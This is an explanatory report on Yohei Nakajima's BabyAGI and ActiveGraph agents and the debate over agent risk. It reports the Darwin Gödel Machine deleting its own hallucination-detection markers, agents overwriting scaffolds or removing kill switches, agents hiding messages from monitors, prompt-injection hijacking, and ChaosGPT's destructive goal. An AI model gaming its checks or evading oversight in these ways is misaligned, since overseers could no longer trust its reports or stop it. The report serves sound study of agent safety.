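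Other self-improving agents have improved more than Nakajima's. He cites gains of 21 to 48 percentage points for GRASP, a 2026 system by Moll and colleagues that writes advice for itself and keeps the advice that passes a held-out test. He points out that his own agent started with 71 to 78 of its 100 answers correct, which left less room to improve. GRASP also provides stronger evidence that held-out tests help, because its accuracy fell back to the starting level when its developers removed the test.

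The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of real software issues from GitHub. But it also learned to remove its own hallucination-detection markers, according to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026). An event log would have recorded this change but not stopped it. Regimes can't edit the program that classifies its failures, which is a more direct safeguard. Nakajima's reason is that a system able to change its measurements could make itself look better without improving.

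### An email cannot be unsent

In the third paper, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (August 2026), Nakajima re-examines his claims about replays and forks and concludes that they hold only under certain conditions. A program may be able to rebuild an agent's past state exactly but not continue safely from it. Even a perfect replay doesn't return the outside world to its earlier condition.

Suppose event 40 in a log is an agent's request to send an email, and event 41 is the mail service's confirmation. If the owner makes a fork after event 39, the new log has no record of the email, but the recipient still has it. If the fork then sends a better version, the recipient gets both. A fork made after event 40 includes the request but not its outcome, so sending the email again might duplicate it, and not sending it might mean it never goes out. A fork made after event 41 can continue, as long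 as the program uses the recorded confirmation instead of resending the email. A follow-up message can correct the first one, but the recipient may already have acted on it.

Nakajima checked every possible fork point in 5,540 public ActiveGraph logs. A log can be forked before its first event, after its last, or between any two consecutive events, which gave 317,296 points. The agent's state could be rebuilt at all of them, but a run can't safely continue from 36,251 because a request to a language model was still unanswered at that point. At another 120,969, a run can continue only if the program reuses recorded answers.

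The 36,251 figure is the number of model requests in the logs, since each request creates one such point. It doesn't measure how often users run into trouble. The logs include 121 actual forks, none of which carried over a model request. Repeating a model call usually costs little money, but repeating a payment or an email could do real harm. Nakajima also made one fork after a completed call, and the program correctly reused the recorded answer, though a stand-in with fixed answers replaced the real model.

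This correction limits what "reversible" can mean in the first paper. An owner can undo an agent's change to its rules, but not the emails it sent or the payments it made under the changed rules. Prior approval therefore matters more than reversibility for an agent that acts outside its own computer.

### Endless runs and accidents of order

Nakajima also showed that a run may never end. A behaviour that responds to a signal by sending the same signal will trigger itself forever, as careless triggers could in BabyAGI 2. ActiveGraph lets the owner cap the number of events, the running time and the cost, which stops a runaway agent but leaves its task unfinished.

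The result of a run can also depend on the order in which the program handles events. If one behaviour sets a value to 1 and another sets it to 2, the last one to run determines the result. Forbidding two behaviours to write the same value would not always prevent this, as a counterexample from Nakajima shows. One behaviour signals that the left side is ready, and another signals that the right side is ready. A third responds to the left signal by checking whether the right one has arrived, and records yes or no. Only the third behaviour records an answer, but that answer depends on which signal the program handles first.

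ActiveGraph runs behaviours in a fixed order, so every replay gives the same result and the dependence on order goes unnoticed. It could surface later, for example if a developer lets behaviours run in parallel or changes the database. It could also confuse a test of self-modification, because a new behaviour may change the outcome through its place in the order, regardless of its merits. Nakajima found no general rule that excludes such effects.

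### Tests by other people

Almost all of this evidence comes from Nakajima's own software and experiments, including the 5,540 logs, which come from ActiveGraph. Outside commentary, such as agentengg's *The Log is the Agent* and *agent logs should be the system of record*, explains the design but doesn't test it.

One outside user tried ActiveGraph in *Edges behaved like operational policy*. The user modelled a software project in four parts, where each part had to pass a check before work on the next could begin. The run produced 94 events. The user then made a fork in which the last check failed, and ActiveGraph's comparison correctly showed that only the last part differed. Forking worked only after the user stored the run in a database instead of in memory. The trial confirms that the basic functions work for someone other than their author, but it involved no language model and no agent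 that changed itself.

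## What has Nakajima said about agent risk and the agent market, and who disagrees?

ActiveGraph is Nakajima's answer to one danger, an agent that changes itself in ways its owner can't see or undo. In spring 2023 he talked mostly about what OpenAI charged, and told Kahn that users should understand the cost of the services they use.

Kahn's article also described dangers that Nakajima's comment did not cover. Agents could help people run cyberattacks, frauds and misinformation campaigns, or they could make purchases their users did not intend. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that accidental charges were the most immediate risk. But he thought agents could become much more powerful than language models alone, and he could easily imagine some being hard to control.

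### His words and other people's

The March 2023 paper *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, published under Nakajima's name, discusses risk at greater length. According to a note at the top, GPT-4 wrote it from his code. The paper lists leaks of private data, harmful output, model errors and a task list that grows faster than the agent can finish it, as happened in LangChain's weather run. It also recommends adding a safety agent to check the system's inputs and outputs, but the code Nakajima released a few days later had none. He raised these subjects by publishing the paper, but GPT-4's sentences are poor evidence of what he believed.

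In his late 2023 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Nakajima said that companies that run chatbots can influence what people think on a large scale, and that this brings "a lot of responsibility" not to take advantage of those people. He was also hopeful about this ability. He had just given a talk at TED AI in San Francisco on how AI could help people understand one another, and he told the podcast that a language model can almost translate between cultures as well as languages.

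His later warnings concern particular systems. In 2024 he advised users of BabyAGI 2o to run it in a safe environment, and in 2026 he argued for logs and approvals when agents modify themselves. He also discussed extinction risk with Cognitive Revolution, weighing it against AI's potential benefits, but the warnings he attaches to his software are about faults users could run into today. He does not argue for or against government regulation of agents in any of these warnings.

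According to VibecodedThis, friends likened BabyAGI to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Kahn told Fortune's readers that it was "not Skynet in diapers".

### The paper clip test

In the paper clip thought experiment, a very capable AI has the sole goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It has nothing against people, but removing them would let it make more paper clips, because they use metal and energy that could go into paper clips and they might switch it off. In a variant, the squiggle maximiser, training leaves the AI with a pointless goal that nobody chose.

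Nakajima gave BabyAGI the paper clip objective soon after his first video spread. He says the agent began by noting that this was dangerous and proposing to create safety protocols. Someone showed the run to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who shared it. Nakajima remembers Yudkowsky remarking that, by starting with safety protocols, the agent was doing better than most big AI companies. VibecodedThis describes Yudkowsky as impressed, though the remark could equally have been a jab at the companies.

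The run provides little evidence about whether such an agent is safe. The prototype produced only text, so it could propose safety protocols without giving anything up, and nothing in the loop would have made later tasks follow them. Nakajima thought the run predated GPT-4, but the paper he posted that month describes an agent running on GPT-4, so it is unclear which model generated the proposal.

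Seth Herd, who has spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, called the paper clip example "hand-picked" in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). He pointed out that online writing about making paper clips is probably mostly about AI safety. A model trained to continue such text would be likely to bring up safety whatever it might do with real machinery. A better test would ask for staples or doorknobs, repeat each run many times, and give the agent potentially harmful tools in a sealed environment.

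### Are agents safer if they think in English?

Nakajima said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that he improves BabyAGI by watching it work and asking what he would have done differently. The host, Nathan Labenz, distrusts comparisons between AI and people because he thinks they make it easy to mislead ourselves. But Nakajima's approach produced an agent whose goal, tasks and results are all in ordinary English, which some safety researchers saw as an opportunity.

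That spring, Herd set out the idea in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, using "agentized" to mean placed in a loop like BabyAGI's. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed the idea at length in a 2023 essay for a competition on AI risk.

Their case starts with how an agent gets its goal. Developers often train AI systems with a reward, a number that is supposed to measure success, and a system may learn to raise the number without doing the job. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot learned to flip the red block over instead. A person can tell a language agent to put the red block on the blue one, and the model can already distinguish stacking from flipping. A language agent should also be able to distinguish means from ends. Another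 AI, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use, whereas a language model can work out that spare keys are useless.

This is persuasive about understanding a goal, but an agent also has to act on what it understands. In April 2023, a reader of *On AutoGPT*, an essay by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, proposed a test in which a man asks an AI assistant to end cancer and it kills all life on Earth. The reader asked GPT-3 four times whether the assistant had satisfied the request, and counted two of the answers as technically yes, although all four condemned the killing. Another reader got similarly mixed answers from GPT-4, but when asked to reduce each one to yes or no, it answered no every time.

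The first reader very tentatively called this good news. The worry was that an agent's log could fill with warnings while one narrow step in the scaffold checked only whether a task served the goal, and let the loop continue. BabyAGI had no step at which an objection from the model could stop the loop.

The other half of the case is that an agent's records are readable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a person, or a less capable AI, could read an agent's plans and shut it down if it was planning to seize power. They think the model inside the agent would have difficulty pursuing a secret goal. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where others could find it. They add that nobody tells the model its answers are driving an agent.

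Nakajima's own later work undercuts that last point, because the model in BabyAGI 2o sees what its tool calls do.

The point about memory holds only if the text means what it appears to mean. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes followed a hint in the prompt and then gave reasons that didn't mention it. They reply that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistake when they tested it. The first point fails for any agent that reads email or web pages, because strangers write part of its prompt. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes how an attacker might hijack an agent to steal confidential information, then use it to damage the victim's reputation or finances and to pick further targets.

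Herd also worried that training might lead models to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that the transcripts would soon be too long for anyone to read without software. He would have liked to tell an agent both to keep its goals unchanged and to let its owner correct them, but he noticed that the first instruction gives the agent a reason to resist correction.

In the discussion of *On AutoGPT*, Herd wrote that such agents are "inherently easy to align", at least on the surface, because a user can ask for profit and for no harm to others in the same sentence. Another reader replied that this worked because OpenAI had worked hard to train GPT-4 to behave, and that anyone with a model's weights could train the caution out. Herd agreed that existing agents benefited from that training. The critic was right on this point, because BabyAGI's scaffold had no values of its own and any caution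 had to come from the model.

The contrast with reward-trained systems has become weaker because developers have changed how they train language models. In a later review of his post, Herd noted that models reasoned step by step less well than he had expected until developers trained them specially for it, as OpenAI did with o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. That training uses rewards, so although the user still states the goal in English, rewards have shaped how the model pursues it. An agent built on language models can also game a measurement, much as the Lego robot did. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed the markers used to detect its hallucinations.

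Herd remains fairly optimistic for a different reason. He now thinks the biggest advantage of agents built on language models is that developers train these models to follow instructions as people intend them, since a system that aims to follow instructions should also accept correction.

### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much language agents reduce the risk that humans permanently lose control of an AGI. They started from figures that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. They then cut the first three figures, once by modest amounts and once by large ones:

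| Step | Carlsmith | Modest cuts | Large cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs as well | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
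| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

They conclude that the risk should fall by roughly a factor of ten. Their examples give factors of about 5 and 200, so the result depends almost entirely on the size of the cuts, which they chose for illustration. Multiplying the cuts also treats them as more independent than they are. If a model's written plans don't reflect what drives its behaviour, safe agents are harder to build and dangerous ones harder to catch, so the first and third figures would both rise again.

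Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write in the essay that it may be safer to avoid agents altogether. They recommend language agents only as the safest kind for people who build agents anyway.

### ChaosGPT

Their estimate leaves out people who deliberately use an AGI to cause a catastrophe. Within two weeks of Auto-GPT's release, someone had given it the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT planned to find the most destructive weapons available, ran a few Google searches and chose the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It could do nothing more harmful than tweet about the bomb.

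People who followed the run drew opposite lessons. In the comments on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, one reader felt less worried than before, because ChaosGPT had wandered without making progress towards its objective. Another had been imagining subtle ways a well-meant AI might go wrong, and now realised that "some idiot" would tell one to destroy the world. Herd wrote that the run gave him his first visceral fear of AGI.

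ChaosGPT failed at its task, which supports the first reader, but it is much stronger as evidence about people. The Center for AI Safety connects it to the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people can each take a dangerous step alone, only one of them has to do it. Anyone could read ChaosGPT's plans, but they were exactly what the person running it had asked for. Readable plans help only if someone willing and able to stop the agent reads them.

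In 2023 OpenAI was often in that position, because agents like BabyAGI called its models for every step. One of Herd's readers pointed out that OpenAI could stop such an agent by cutting off its access, but that an agent running on an open-source model couldn't be stopped this way. Nathan Benaich, who runs the London venture firm Air Street Capital, told Kahn that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day power these agents. Developers have since released such models.

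Herd's own answer was very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. Several readers objected that this would wreck the internet's security, and one added that it would not solve the problem. Herd acknowledged that his proposal for English-language goals does not protect against a user with bad intentions.

### Was it better to build weak agents early?

After Nakajima published a simple recipe for agents, Mowshowitz responded in *AI 6 Agents of Change*, where he mistakenly called the program AutoGPT. He wrote sarcastically that anyone creating agents with arbitrary goals should of course make them open source, or nobody would learn everything that could go wrong, but then said he basically agreed.

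Mowshowitz argued that people were going to turn language models into agents sooner or later. If they waited until models were much stronger, the first agents would be dangerous and nobody would have experience controlling them, a problem he called an "agent overhang". He thought it was better for things to go wrong while the damage would be small. One reader of *On AutoGPT* responded by writing a kill switch for Auto-GPT, the kind of precaution one would expect if Mowshowitz was right. Another reader welcomed the switch but warned that a more capable agent might find and remove it. BabyAGI 2o can overwrite its own scaffold, which shows that little would stop an agent from removing such a switch.

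The best objection came from a reader who questioned whether agents were inevitable. Mowshowitz had written that people were asked not to build agents and built them anyway, but the reader thought the AI safety community had resisted only weakly. The reader also argued that Auto-GPT was itself the main evidence that restraint would fail, so its existence could hardly justify building it.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about Nakajima's release in particular, because Auto-GPT appeared independently within days and a loop of three prompts was an easy idea to have. The benefit of the release is less certain. Early failures are useful if developers change their designs in response, but Nakajima's next programs gave the model more freedom, and he added logs and approvals only in 2026.

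### How he expected agents to sell

According to Mowshowitz, Nakajima was considering making the agent a partner in his venture fund soon after the release. Mowshowitz thought this was very premature. By the end of the year Nakajima was using agents as research assistants. He could ask one to find people in his contact database who lived in San Diego, look up what they were working on and write a report. For web research he often used another developer's version, BabyAGI UI, because his own versions "aren't that stable".

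Nakajima expected agents for particular jobs to succeed before general ones. He told Cognitive Revolution that a general agent takes longer to build and that it is harder to find customers it satisfies every time. A company that starts with one type of customer and one problem knows what to build and whom to charge. He said, without giving figures, that most agent startups with revenue were of this kind, and he expected them to become more general over time. BabyAGI didn't need to make money, so he could take the slower, general approach himself.

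The notes to *Yohei Nakajima: BabyAGI, AI Agents, & AI Investing*, an episode of the podcast Around the Prompt, similarly state that products for a specific task or industry can capture value quickly.

Kahn and Benaich saw the market differently. Kahn thought free programs like BabyAGI could threaten startups building commercial assistants, such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection AI, which had raised $225 million. Benaich thought the important questions were which tasks suited agents and how robust agents would be when the wider public gave them unusual tasks. Nakajima's advice fits Benaich's concern, because a specialised agent gets fewer unexpected tasks.

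Nakajima was right that general agents would take time. Herd had predicted an internet full of language-model bots within a year, but later wrote that progress had been slower, partly because agents struggled to read web pages until models could process images of them. Nakajima's expectation about who would build general agents is more doubtful. By the time of Herd's review, large developers were building them too. Anthropic had a version of Claude that operates a computer, and Google DeepMind had Astra and Mariner. A startup that hopes to grow out of its niche may have to compete with the company that supplies its model.

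### What he stands to gain

Nakajima chose to back agent companies instead of running one, partly because in 2023 he was not sure where agents would succeed. He later announced the Agent Fund. Jason Jacobs's podcast The Next Next describes it as a rolling fund on the investment platform AngelList that puts $50,000 to $200,000 into each agent company it backs.

Nakajima gains when founders and investors take agents seriously, because his free software brings him companies to invest in. But he has been frank about his programs' faults, so his technical statements are hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

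His financial interest matters more in his choice of risks to write about. Better software can reduce runaway bills, unsafe code and untraceable changes, and a startup he funds might sell that software. If developers followed the advice in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, part of the market he invests in would disappear.
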